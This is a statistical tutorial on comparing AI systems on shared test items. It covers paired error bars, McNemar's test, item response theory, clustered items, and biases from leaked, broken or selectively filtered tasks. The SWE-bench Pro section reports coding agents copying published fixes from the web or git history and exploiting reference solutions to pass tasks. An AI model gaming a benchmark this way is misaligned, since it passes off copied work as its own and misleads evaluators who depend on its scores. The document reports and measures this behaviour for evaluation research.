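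Similar assumptions appear when one grader checks another. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) corrects an automated judge's estimated error rates for mistakes in the human labels used to calibrate it. The correction requires the judge's and the human's errors to be independent given whether the answer is truly correct. If both accept the same plausible wrong answers, the judge will look more reliable than it is. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that using one model's answers to grade others inflates the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because the judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

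With a panel of judges, how much each vote should count depends on whether the judges err independently given the correct label. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) derives the best rule for judges who do. If each judge is equally accurate on both labels, a judge who is right with probability p gets a weight proportional to log(p/(1 − p)). One judge who is right 90% of the time then has a weight of 2.20, and three who are right 70% of the time have a combined weight of 2.54, so the three can outvote the one. If the three are near copies of each other, their agreement should count for little more than one vote of weight 0.85, and the better judge should prevail.

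### Ability, difficulty and local independence

Item response theory, which educational testing uses to model answers question by question instead of through total scores, calls its version of the assumption local independence. The simplest form of the theory, the Rasch model, gives competitor m an ability θ_m and item i a difficulty b_i. The probability p of a correct answer then satisfies

log(p/(1 − p)) = θ_m − b_i

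Baucks, Wiskott and Schmucker (2025), in *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook*, apply the model to university courses. Local independence then means that, given a student's ability and a course's difficulty, the student's results in other courses don't help predict whether the student will pass. This might not hold for two courses that rely on the same piece of earlier mathematics, because a student who never learned it would be likely to fail both, whatever the student's general ability.

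This looks more like independence between items than between competitors, but the likelihood assumes both. It multiplies a probability for every cell in a grid with one row per competitor and one column per item, so it treats the cells in a row as independent given the competitor's ability, and the cells in a column as independent given the item's difficulty. When language models answer each item in a new session with fresh randomness, the chance part of each answer poses little problem. The weaker assumption is that one number per competitor and one per item capture all the conditional means. Whatever those numbers miss goes into the residuals, which may then be correlated across similar items or similar competitors.

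*Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* compares two small models, both variants of Mistral 7B, that got 109 and 113 of 250 questions right on a task about humorous edits to names. One led by about 30 percentage points on questions whose correct option was A, and the other led by about 35 points on those whose correct option was C. In the Rasch model, the more able competitor has the better chance on every item, so the lead should change sides only by luck. The pair was chosen from 1,348 models as an illustration, so gaps this large may be unusual. Still, a difficulty score for each question could not make these two models' results independent, because the position of the correct option affects them in opposite ways.

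Researchers can respond by conditioning on more variables. LSIRM places competitors and items on a map and lowers the chance of success as the distance between them grows. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), which compares language models across prompt languages, gives each model a separate ability in each language and states local independence as a formal assumption. The item's difficulty then cancels when comparing the same model's results on the same item in two languages. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the idea to judging. It assumes that verdicts on separate criteria are independent given the quality of the answer, and checks pairs of criteria for remaining dependence.

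### Why some factor always fits

When a measured factor fails to make two scores independent, an unmeasured one might. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a similar idea as a principle in *The Direction of Time* (1956). Under this principle, if two events happen together more often than independence predicts, and neither causes the other, they have a common cause that makes each more likely. The events are independent given that the cause is present, and also given that it is absent.

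A hard test item affects two systems the way tainted food affects two actors in Reichenbach's example. The actors are the leads in a theatre troupe, and they eat together. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, which supplies the numbers, their food is tainted 10% of the time, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise. Each is therefore ill 17% of the time, and they are ill together 7.3% of the time, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were independent.

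Nancy Cartwright challenged the principle by imagining a factory process that produces a useful chemical 80% of the time and releases a pollutant whenever it does so. Given that the process has started, the two appear together with probability 0.8, although independence would give 0.64. Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists. However, two test entries that reuse one randomly generated answer closely resemble it, and their scores are independent given E only if E includes that answer.

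That is a sensible repair when the shared answer is recorded. When it isn't, a suitable factor is too easy to find. Suppes and Zanotti proved that, for any set of two-valued variables, some hidden variable makes them conditionally independent if and only if they have a joint distribution. Certain quantum measurements don't have one, but competitors' right-or-wrong results on the same items always do, because the table of results provides it, so a suitable hidden variable always exists for them.

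The proof constructs the hidden variable from the results. For two competitors, the variable has four values: "both right", "only A right", "only B right" and "both wrong". Each value fixes both scores, and a fixed score is independent of everything. Suppes and Zanotti call this variable artificial and of little scientific interest. They also show that a hidden variable need not fix the results completely. Two normally distributed scores with a positive correlation r are conditionally independent given a factor whose correlation with each score is √r. At r = 0.5, √r is 0.71, the same as the correlation with true difficulty in the earlier example. The correlation between two scores therefore cannot by itself establish that difficulty produced it.

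The claim that two scores are independent given *some* shared factor therefore rules nothing out. It becomes testable when the analyst names the factor and observes it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), for example, simulates judges who vote independently given an item's correct label and difficulty level, and compares their majority vote with that of the real judges. Any gap is evidence about independence given that particular choice of E. It could come from shared errors, or from differences in difficulty too fine for the levels to capture.

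The other way to give content to the claim is to restrict the form of the hidden factor. *A Collection of Probabilistic Hidden Variable Theorems and Counterexamples* includes a theorem that, with an added symmetry condition on the expected values of the two variables, a hidden variable exists only if their correlation is not negative. This is because, as with Eckhardt and Lee's programs, if both competitors have the same conditional mean at every value of the factor, the covariance of their scores is a variance and so cannot be negative.

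Holland and Rosenbaum (1985), in *Conditional Association and Unidimensionality in Monotone Latent Variable Models IRT*, drop the requirement that the variables respond identically. They assume that the responses are independent given a single numerical factor and that they all tend to rise with it. In a comparison, the factor could be how easy an item is. Any two competitors' scores must then have a covariance of zero or more, even among items selected by how other competitors did on them. A negative covariance in such a group of items, beyond what chance would produce, would rule out every model of this kind, whatever the exact curve relating easiness to success. A positive covariance would be compatible with the assumptions but would not prove them.

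All of these restrictions are needed. Junker (1990), in *Progress in Characterizing Strictly Unidimensional IRT Representations*, shows that the model can fit any set of right-or-wrong data if an analyst completely drops local independence, the requirement that success rises with the factor, or the limit on the number of dimensions. If success need not rise with the factor, a single number can encode every answer as a string of binary digits. With unlimited dimensions, each answer can have its own. An analyst who keeps adding hidden dimensions until the competitors look independent is moving towards one dimension per answer, and each added dimension makes the fit less informative.

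## Comparing systems on the same test items

Because two systems tend to find the same items hard, it is best to measure the gap between them item by item. For item i, let d_i be A's score minus B's, and let d̄ be the mean of all n differences. This mean is the estimated gap. Its standard error depends on how widely the differences scatter around it:

SE = √[ Σ(d_i − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

This is the paired standard error, and the 95% confidence interval is d̄ ± 1.96 × SE. Rounded to whole items, the probabilities in the worked comparison of 150 items give these results:

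| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 74 | 31 | 105 |
| A wrong | 16 | 29 | 45 |
| Total | 90 | 60 | 150 |

The difference is 1 on 31 items, −1 on 16 and 0 on the other 103, so the mean is 15/150, or 10 percentage points. The squared distances from that mean add up to 31 × 0.9² + 16 × 1.1² + 103 × 0.1² = 45.5. Dividing by 150 × 149 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 4.5 points and an interval from 1.2 to 18.8 points. These match the earlier results, but this method doesn't require calculating the covariance separately.

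Someone who has only the two standard errors and the correlation r between the scores can instead calculate the standard error of the gap as √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B). Miller therefore encourages developers to publish the correlation whenever they report on two or more models. For example, Claude Opus 5 leads Claude Fable 5 by 4.3 points on Terminal-Bench-Science. If the correlation were one half, as is typical of current models, the standard error of the gap would be 3.5 to 4.5 points instead of 5 to 6.4, and the lead would still be only about one standard error.

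### Right-or-wrong scores

When every score is 0 or 1, an item favours one system only if that system gets it right and the other gets it wrong. McNemar's test uses only these discordant items. If the systems are equally good, each discordant item is equally likely to favour either, like the toss of a fair coin. The worked comparison has 47 discordant items, split 31 to 16. A fair coin tossed 47 times gives a split at least that uneven with probability 0.040, the p-value of the exact test.

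With many discordant items, analysts often use an approximation. Writing b and c for the two counts, they calculate

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and call the gap significant at the 5% level if the result exceeds 3.84. Here it is 14²/47 = 4.17. The 1 in the numerator is a continuity correction, which allows for the fact that counts are whole numbers while the reference distribution is continuous.

The number of discordant items matters as much as the size of the lead. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an invented example in which a repair method fixes 8 of a model's wrong answers and breaks 1 right one. The exact p-value is 20/512, or 0.039. *PriorProof* (2026) compares an automated measure of how novel a mathematical proof's technique is with a language model's judgments. Only the measure was right on 8 pairs of proofs and only the model on 15,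 for a p-value of 0.210. The lead is seven items in both cases, but a lead that large is much less likely to arise by chance among 9 discordant items than among 23.

According to *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), items on which both competitors agree "carry no information about a difference between them". This is true of whether a difference exists, but not of how large it is. If 31 items are answered correctly only by one system and 16 only by the other, the p-value is the same on a test of 150 items as on one of 1,500, but the gap in accuracy falls from 10 percentage points to 1. It is therefore best to report a confidence interval for the gap along with the p-value.

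Before paired tests became common, many researchers compared two error rates as if they came from separate test sets. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, admitted to having done so and examined the consequences. In one simulation, two algorithms had equal error rates overall, but each was weak on the half of the data where the other was strong. The unpaired test too often found differences that did not exist. With real algorithms, its false positive rate was acceptable, but it often missed real differences. The covariance between the two algorithms' errors was negative in the simulation and probably positive with the real algorithms, which would explain both results.

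Another common method, the paired bootstrap, repeatedly draws n of the n test items with replacement, keeping A's and B's scores on each item together, and recalculates the gap each time. Wang shows that the bootstrap, the paired standard error and the coin-toss argument behind McNemar's test give nearly the same answer on large tests. In the worked comparison, the paired standard error gives z = 2.22 and the coin-toss argument gives z = 15/√47 = 2.19.

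### Chance in the answers and chance in the items

The gap between two systems' scores can vary for two reasons. The systems may answer the same items differently on another run, which Wang calls prediction noise, or the test may contain different items, which Wang calls data noise. The total variance is the sum of the variances from these two sources. In the worked comparison, A's score has a standard error of 3.1 points from prediction noise and 2.0 from data noise. For the gap between A and B, the corresponding standard errors are 4.5 and 0.4 points.

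If an evaluator cares only about the items on the test, only prediction noise counts. Wang's examples are a driving-theory test whose questions are public and a set of important open problems. In most tests the items represent others like them, so data noise counts too. Wang criticizes the developers of Terminal-Bench, which has fewer than 100 tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on prediction noise alone. Running a system repeatedly on the same tasks doesn't show how it would do on others.

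The distinction hardly affects a single run of the worked comparison, where prediction noise dominates the gap. It matters once an analyst averages several runs per item. Prediction noise shrinks towards zero with more runs, while data noise stays the same. Wang calculates the effect on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two models that are right about half the time:

| Method | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
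|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing and averaging help equally when used alone, and far more when combined. In Wang's simple model, pairing removes the half of the variance that comes from item difficulty, and averaging removes the half that comes from luck. The remaining 1 to 2 points arise because real systems differ somewhat in which items are hard for them.

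Wang gives the example of two training runs of a coding model that started from the same saved version and were tested on SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired analysis did not detect a difference between them. A paired analysis gave a z-score of 1.7, just short of significance, and averaging each problem's scores over five successive versions raised it to 3.5.

The last column of the table gives the smallest *observed* gap that would be significant. A true gap of exactly that size would reach significance only about half the time, so someone planning a test needs a wider margin. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ at the 5% level, Miller's formula for the number of items is

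n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

where ω² is the variance of the difference in conditional means, σ_A² and σ_B² are the average residual variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per item. In the worked comparison, a true gap of 10 points requires 236 items with one run each. With 150 items, the chance of a significant result is only about 61%, so a team could easily repeat the test and fail to confirm the first finding.

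Four runs per item would reduce the number of items needed to 61, or 244 answers from each system instead of 236. When prediction noise dominates, extra runs are nearly as good as extra items. New items are still preferable if they are no harder to obtain than extra runs, because they reduce both kinds of noise.

An analyst who averages results and treats four answers to one question as four separate items will get an error bar that is too narrow, because all four depend on the difficulty of that question. Estimating prediction noise from a handful of total scores is valid but much less precise than using the results for each item. In Wang's simulation of 100 items and five runs, the estimate from total scores had about 500 times the variance.

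Sampling temperature controls how much randomness enters a model's output. Miller advises against lowering it to reduce noise, because this changes the system under test and can turn variance due to luck into variance due to difficulty. Suppose a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero it always gives its likelier answer, so each chance becomes exactly 0 or 1. The variance due to luck disappears, but the variance due to difficulty rises from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang observed a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise was data noise at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total was about the same.

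With enough runs, even a tiny gap becomes statistically significant. Wang imagines two models answering 100 true-or-false questions, where one has a 60% chance of getting each question right and the other has a 61% chance. A single run could not reliably show which is better, because the gap would have a standard error of 7 points, but averaging over enough runs would. If each model gave its most frequent answer over many attempts, both would score 100%. Whether the one-point gap matters therefore depends on how people will use the models.

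### Items that come in groups

All the error bars so far, and McNemar's test, assume that the items are independent. Miller's standard error for a gap allows for clusters, such as translations of one question or several questions about one passage:

SE = (1/n) × √[ Σ_c ( Σ_i (d_ic − d̄) )² ]

Here d_ic is the difference on item i of cluster c. The analyst adds the deviations within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, and then sums the squares across clusters. If a passage favours A throughout, its deviations accumulate before the squaring and widen the error bar. If deviations within a cluster are unrelated, they tend to cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary paired standard error.

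Miller applied the corresponding formula for a single score to results from Anthropic's models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H include several questions about each passage, and MGSM is the translated mathematics test. The last column, calculated here from the two standard errors, is the number of independent items that would give the same precision.

| Test | Items | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Equivalent independent items |
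|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,040 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,850 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

These ratios do not apply directly to the gap between two systems. A passage that is equally hard for both lowers both scores without changing the differences between them, so pairing removes some of the clustering along with the difficulty. Clusters still matter when they favour one system. Suppose the 150 items in the worked comparison came from 50 passages with three questions each, and the differences within a passage had a correlation of 0.2. For equal clusters of m items with correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is 1.4 here. The standard error would rise from 4.5 to 5.3 points, z would fall to 1.87, and the gap would no longer be significant. Wang's measurements omit this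 correction, so they probably understate the noise on tests like DROP and MGSM.

### Training on overlapping data

A similar problem arises when researchers compare learning algorithms instead of finished systems. Dietterich illustrates the difference with two companies. One sells a blood-cell classifier and needs the best trained program, so McNemar's test on one pair of trained programs is enough. The other sells a junk-mail filter that keeps learning from each customer's mail, so it needs the best algorithm. It also has to know how much the result depends on the training data, which means training both algorithms more than once.

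Researchers rarely have enough data for a fresh training set each time, so they reuse what they have. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into ten parts, train both algorithms on nine, test them on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test set. Any two training sets share eight of the ten parts. Other researchers split the data at random many times, so the test sets overlap as well. An ordinary paired t-test treats the differences between the two algorithms' scores on each split as independent, although the splits share much of their data.

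Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, worked out what this does to the error bar. Let ρ be the correlation between the differences from any two of J splits. A positive correlation means that part of the error shifts all J differences together. That part leaves no trace in their spread, and averaging more splits does not reduce it. With S² for the sample variance of the differences, the ordinary test takes the variance of their mean to be S²/J. Nadeau and Bengio replace this with

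(1/J + n₂/n₁) × S²

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the training and test sets. With 30 random splits that use two thirds of the data for training, the factor in brackets is 1/30 + 1/2 = 0.533 instead of 0.033. The corrected standard error is four times the ordinary one, so a t of 4 becomes a t of 1. More splits would widen the discrepancy, because the ordinary error bar would keep shrinking while the corrected one would level off.

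The correction assumes that ρ equals the share of the data in the test set, which is exact only if an algorithm's error on an item doesn't depend on which examples it trained on. To see how well it works anyway, Nadeau and Bengio compared two algorithms on 500 samples of 300 examples each from a letter-recognition data set. They set the tests to give false positives 10% of the time. The ordinary test on random splits gave far more, and the corrected test stayed close to 10%. Weka, a widely used machine-learning toolkit, includes the correction in its *PairedCorrectedTTester*.

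Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for every distribution of data. They also found that methods that ignore the overlap can "grossly underestimate variance".

Another approach avoids most of the overlap between training sets. Dietterich's 5×2 cross-validation test splits the data in half five times, and each half serves once for training and once for testing. The two training sets within a split share no data, though training sets from different splits still do. The test requires training each algorithm ten times, and Nadeau and Bengio found it less powerful than their own. When researchers can train each algorithm only once, Dietterich recommends McNemar's test, the only one of the five he studied with an acceptable rate of false positives in that situation. Most large language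 models today can be trained only once, so a significant result usually means that one finished model is better than another, and is only weak evidence of which training method is better.

### More than two systems

Blocking extends pairing to any number of systems by treating each item as a block and comparing the systems within it. In an analysis of variance, the F statistic is the variation between the systems' mean scores divided by the residual variation, and it is close to 1 on average if all the systems are equally good. With two systems, F is the square of the paired z.

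When Mandujano Reyes compared six models on MMLU-Pro, F was 2.90 (p = 0.013) without blocking and 4.45 (p = 0.0005) with blocking. The models' means were the same in both analyses. Blocking removed the effect of question difficulty from the residual, whose variance fell from about 0.19 to 0.13.

A high F indicates that some of the systems differ, but not which ones. Comparing six models in pairs takes 15 tests, and if each has a 5% risk of a false positive, the risk of at least one false positive can be much higher. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models, which make six pairs, and found at least one false difference 19% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%. In the MMLU-Pro data, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and 3 after it.

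Pairing strengthened the overall test but did not change the count of five, because the models' scores were less correlated than usual. The fitted variances were 0.011 for subject categories, 0.057 for questions within a category and 0.127 for the residual, so two models' scores had a correlation of about (0.011 + 0.057)/0.194 = 0.35. At that correlation, pairing lowers the standard error of a gap by about a fifth, which was not enough to move another pair across the threshold. Here, the number of comparisons affected the ranking more than pairing did.

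An easy mistake is to leave out question effects when fitting a mixed model, which estimates the systems' effects together with random effects for groups of items. Mandujano Reyes first fitted such a model to the same data with only the 14 subject categories as groups. The standard error of a gap was 1.57 points, close to the unpaired value. Adding an effect for each question, the only term that accounts for the models answering the same items, reduced it to 1.30. The category effects could not reduce it much because every model answered the same questions in every category, so a hard category lowered all their scores alike.

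Two of the three surviving differences were also significant in the corrected mixed model. The third, between Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B, narrowly missed significance in that model, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033, but was just significant in the direct paired test. It would be unwise to rank the two systems on either result, since both are so close to the threshold.

Right-or-wrong scores do not follow the bell curve that the F-test assumes, but the approximation worked well with 1,497 questions. The Friedman test, which uses only the models' ranks on each question, gave the same p-value to two significant figures. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) uses Cochran's Q to test for any difference among several models' right-or-wrong scores, and exact McNemar tests to compare individual pairs of models.

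### An error bar for every pair

A paired standard error applies to a pair of systems, but leaderboards list one system per row, and readers expect one error bar per row. Suppose B and B′ are two versions of one model and A is a very different model. The gap between A and either version might have a standard error of 4 points, and the gap between B and B′ a standard error of 1 point. If B leads B′ by 3 points, the lead is significant, but error bars wide enough for comparisons with A would make it look insignificant.

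Some leaderboards give each model a single error bar. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences, combines each model's comparisons with all other models, and CRUXEval's developers compared every model with one fixed reference. Wang objects that both approaches lose information specific to each pair of models.

Wang instead calculates the paired standard error for every pair of models and plots it against accuracy. On most tests the points lie close to a single curve, so a leaderboard can publish that curve, and unusual pairs stand out. The curve also supports Wang's rule of thumb that the standard error of the gap between two models' scores is about the same as the standard error of one score. This pattern was observed in more than 100,000 pairs of models, all on tests whose questions have correct answers, but theory doesn't guarantee it.

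The rule is only moderately accurate for Mandujano Reyes's six models. Their individual scores had standard errors of 1.10 to 1.17 points, while the paired standard errors ranged from 1.13 for Yi-6B and its chat version to 1.40 for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-v0.1. The rule works well for the two closely related Yi models but makes the error bar almost a fifth too narrow for Qwen and Mistral. In the worked comparison, it would give 3.7 points instead of 4.5. It is good enough for judging published scores when nothing else is available, but the actual paired differences are needed when the result is close.

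Plotting all pairs also doesn't correct for the number of comparisons. The 134 systems in the SWE-bench Verified data make 8,911 pairs, and if all the systems were equally good, about 450 pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. Picking out the most striking pair therefore amounts to running thousands of tests. A reader who chose two systems before looking at the scores needs only one test, using the item-by-item results for those two.

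## Test items that do not treat both systems alike

The paired difference cancels an item's difficulty only if the item is equally difficult for both systems. Even when A and B answer identical items, one may be able to look up an answer or remember it from training, while the other has to work it out. Such items produce an interaction between system and item, which a longer test does not remove.

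SWE-bench Pro illustrates most of these problems. Its 731 public tasks come from the histories of real software projects. A coding agent receives a description of a change and the code from before that change, and must write a solution that passes hidden tests.

### Answers within reach

Programmers have already made every one of these changes, so the finished code is on the public web. It may also be in the copy the agent receives, if that copy includes the project's later history in git, the program that records successive versions of code. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used an automated auditor to examine 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max, as Jain describes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. In 57% of the runs, the model found the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word, and in 9% it extracted the fix from the git history.

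Cursor then repeated the benchmark with the history sealed and internet access restricted to an approved list of sites for installing software packages:

| | Standard conditions | Restricted conditions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |
| Gap | 12.4 points | 19.0 points | |

The standard conditions understated Opus's lead by 6.6 points. Cursor makes Composer 2.5, so it is not a neutral tester, but the stricter conditions lowered its own model's score more than Opus's.

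The number of copied answers overstates how much a leak inflates a score, because the system may have been able to solve some of those items unaided. If a system looks up the answer on a share u of the items, and would otherwise have solved a proportion p of those, the leak adds u(1 − p) to its score. Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, or about 55 of its 87.1 points, but its score fell by only 14.1 points when it lost access. If the restrictions did no other harm, it could have solved about three quarters of those tasks unaided. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that a frontier model copied fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved, and still solved 237 of them with GitHub blocked.

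The bias in the gap is the difference between the two systems' values of u(1 − p). A weaker system can gain more from a leak because it would have solved fewer of the items itself, but only if it finds the answers. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on SWE-bench Pro under Cursor's restrictions. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test, Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points under standard conditions and trailed it by 4.5 under restricted ones.

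The use of leaks also varies between models from the same company. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined successful runs for evidence of deliberate exploits, most of which involved finding reference solutions. Among 49 SWE-bench Pro tasks that both Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5 passed, Opus 4.7 used an exploit on 24% and Fable 5 on 73%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used one on 68% of 104 tasks, and its successor GPT-6 Astra on none of 96. These runs did not all have the same access to the web and to git history, so the differences may reflect access as well as each model's tendency to use exploits.

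Blocking one route to leaked material can leave another open. In one task, Luo and colleagues blocked the route through git but left a readable copy of a hidden test elsewhere on the machine, and one of seven new attempts found it. Restrictions can also remove legitimate help, such as online documentation. Jain accepts that some tests should allow wide access because programmers have it too. But a lead gained by copying published fixes won't carry over to bugs that nobody has fixed.

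Restrictions on the test machine cannot remove what a model learned in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which one model questioned three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about SWE-bench Verified tasks. All three reproduced fixes or exact details for some tasks. This shows that they had all seen some of the material, but not how much it raised each model's score. If it raised all three scores equally, the gaps between them would be unbiased.

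### Broken tasks

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, and in July it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents supervised by researchers then judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Some tests require details that the task description omits, and others are so weak that incomplete work passes.

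Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 tasks (66%). Their count is higher partly because it includes faults in the grading set-up or the software environment, which account for about half of the 480.

If neither system can pass a share f of the items, and the gap on the remaining items is δ, the measured gap is (1 − f)δ. In the worked comparison, where A scored 70% and B 60%, making 30% of the items impossible would lower the scores to 49% and 42% and shrink the gap from 10 points to 7. With 150 items, the standard error of the gap would fall only from 4.5 points to 3.8, so z would drop from 2.24 to 1.86 and the gap would no longer be significant. Shortening the test to 105 items would have about the same effect on z. Items checked so weakly that both systems always pass shrink the gap in the same proportion. Both faults make a real difference harder to detect, though neither favours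 A or B.

The effect is different when a system can pass a broken task from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one task required a parameter, "edit_only", that the task description did not specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. A reader who had audited all of SWE-bench Pro concluded, in a comment on the blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, that 15–24% of its tasks are unsolvable unless the model guesses or remembers what the original programmers did.

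Let m_A and m_B be the shares of such tasks on which each system remembers the missing detail. The measured gap becomes

(1 − f)δ + f(m_A − m_B)

With f = 0.3 and δ = 10 points, suppose B has memorized the detail in half of the broken tasks and A in none. The gap is then 7 − 15 = −8 points, so B appears better despite being the weaker system. B would tie with A by memorizing only 23% of the details. A broken benchmark is therefore a bigger problem when its tasks and solutions are public.

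A faulty grader can also penalise one system's way of working. SWE-bench Pro's original grader failed a combined 44 correct runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 because the agent had sensibly updated a test file that the grader also needed to change. On the physics test PHYBench, the grader gave no marks for the answer P/(3√6) because the key listed the same quantity as √6P/18. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) regraded the test in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* and dropped 13 of its 100 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had led GPT-5.6 Sol by 46.5% to 26.5%, but after the corrections they scored 89.9% and 90.2% respectively.

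Repairing faulty test items can change a ranking as well as raise scores. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of its 89 tasks, including one that asked for a database query in one language but tested for another. Most systems improved after the fixes, but by different amounts. The largest gain was 12.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code.

### Items chosen by their results

Test designers often keep the items that current models fail, because those leave room for improvement. This can create a gap between two systems that are exactly alike. Suppose A and B each succeed with probability 0.9 on half the items and 0.3 on the rest, so both have an expected score of 0.6. A designer runs A once and keeps only the items it failed:

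| Items | Share of full test | Chance that A fails | Share of kept items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 0.1 | 12.5% |
| Hard | 50% | 0.7 | 87.5% |

A's recorded score on the kept items is 0. B's expected score is 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.3 = 0.375, so B seems to be 37.5 percentage points better. A's expected score on a second run of the same items is also 0.375.

Statisticians call this selection on a common effect. A's failure on an item has two causes, the item's difficulty and A's luck in that run. These are unrelated across the full test but linked among the failures, because A fails an easy item only when it is especially unlucky. A's residuals therefore average −0.375 on the kept items instead of zero, while B's still average zero. If A is run again on the kept items, its residuals average zero too. For this reason, *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient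 Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) chooses tasks using past runs and measures performance only on later runs.

Rerunning both systems on the items A failed does not make the comparison fair if different items are hard for each system. Suppose A has a 0.9 chance of passing each item in one half of the test and a 0.3 chance in the other half, while B's chances are reversed. Both have an expected score of 0.6 on the full test. On the items A failed, however, the expected scores in a fresh run are 0.375 for A and 0.825 for B, and further runs will not close that gap.

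Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, found a large effect of this kind in a set of multiple-choice questions for Ukrainian judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 was given the four options without the question, and Ovcharov removed every item that it answered correctly in at least five of eight attempts. On the 8,128 remaining items, again without the question, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. Because these scores come from a separate run, chance misses during the filtering are unlikely to explain much of Haiku's deficit. The filter kept items on which Haiku tends to choose a wrong option. Models that tended to choose the same options as Haiku also tended to have larger drops in score from the filtering, though this relationship was moderate.

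Filtering can also change how other models rank. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language tests against each of 18 models in turn. Their method trains simple classifiers on one model's internal representations and removes the items the classifiers get right. Almost every model fell in the ranking when the filter was based on the same pretrained model, and the order of the others changed with the choice of filter. These changes were partly noise. On one test where most models had scored 80–90%, filtering with the strongest model left none above 45%, with scores so close together that small differences could reorder them.

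The same procedure collects faulty items, because good models fail questions with wrong answer keys. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) rejected questions that existing models answered correctly and had experts review the rest. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and still found 16 whose official answer was wrong or physically impossible. Phang and colleagues likewise found that filtering with stronger models left more items on which human annotators disagreed.

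Auditors introduce a similar bias if they examine only the items that one system failed. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. The audit did not check the other 362. For four of their six physics tests, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, and dropped those with faults. A faulty question that only a rival system failed would stay in the test.

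After 86 of the 202 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam were removed, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.3 to 3.0 points. If neither model could have answered any of the removed questions correctly, the lead would have grown only to 0.4. A three-point lead on the remaining 116 questions could easily be luck, but selection would also widen the gap.

Sometimes an analyst can measure the effect of selection directly. Luo and colleagues counted exploits only on tasks that a model passed, and a model that stops using a leak may fail the task, which then drops out of the count. The exploit rate fell from 73% for Fable 5 to 11% for its successor, Fable 5.1. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5's rate was 67%, so selection explains only about 7 points of the drop.

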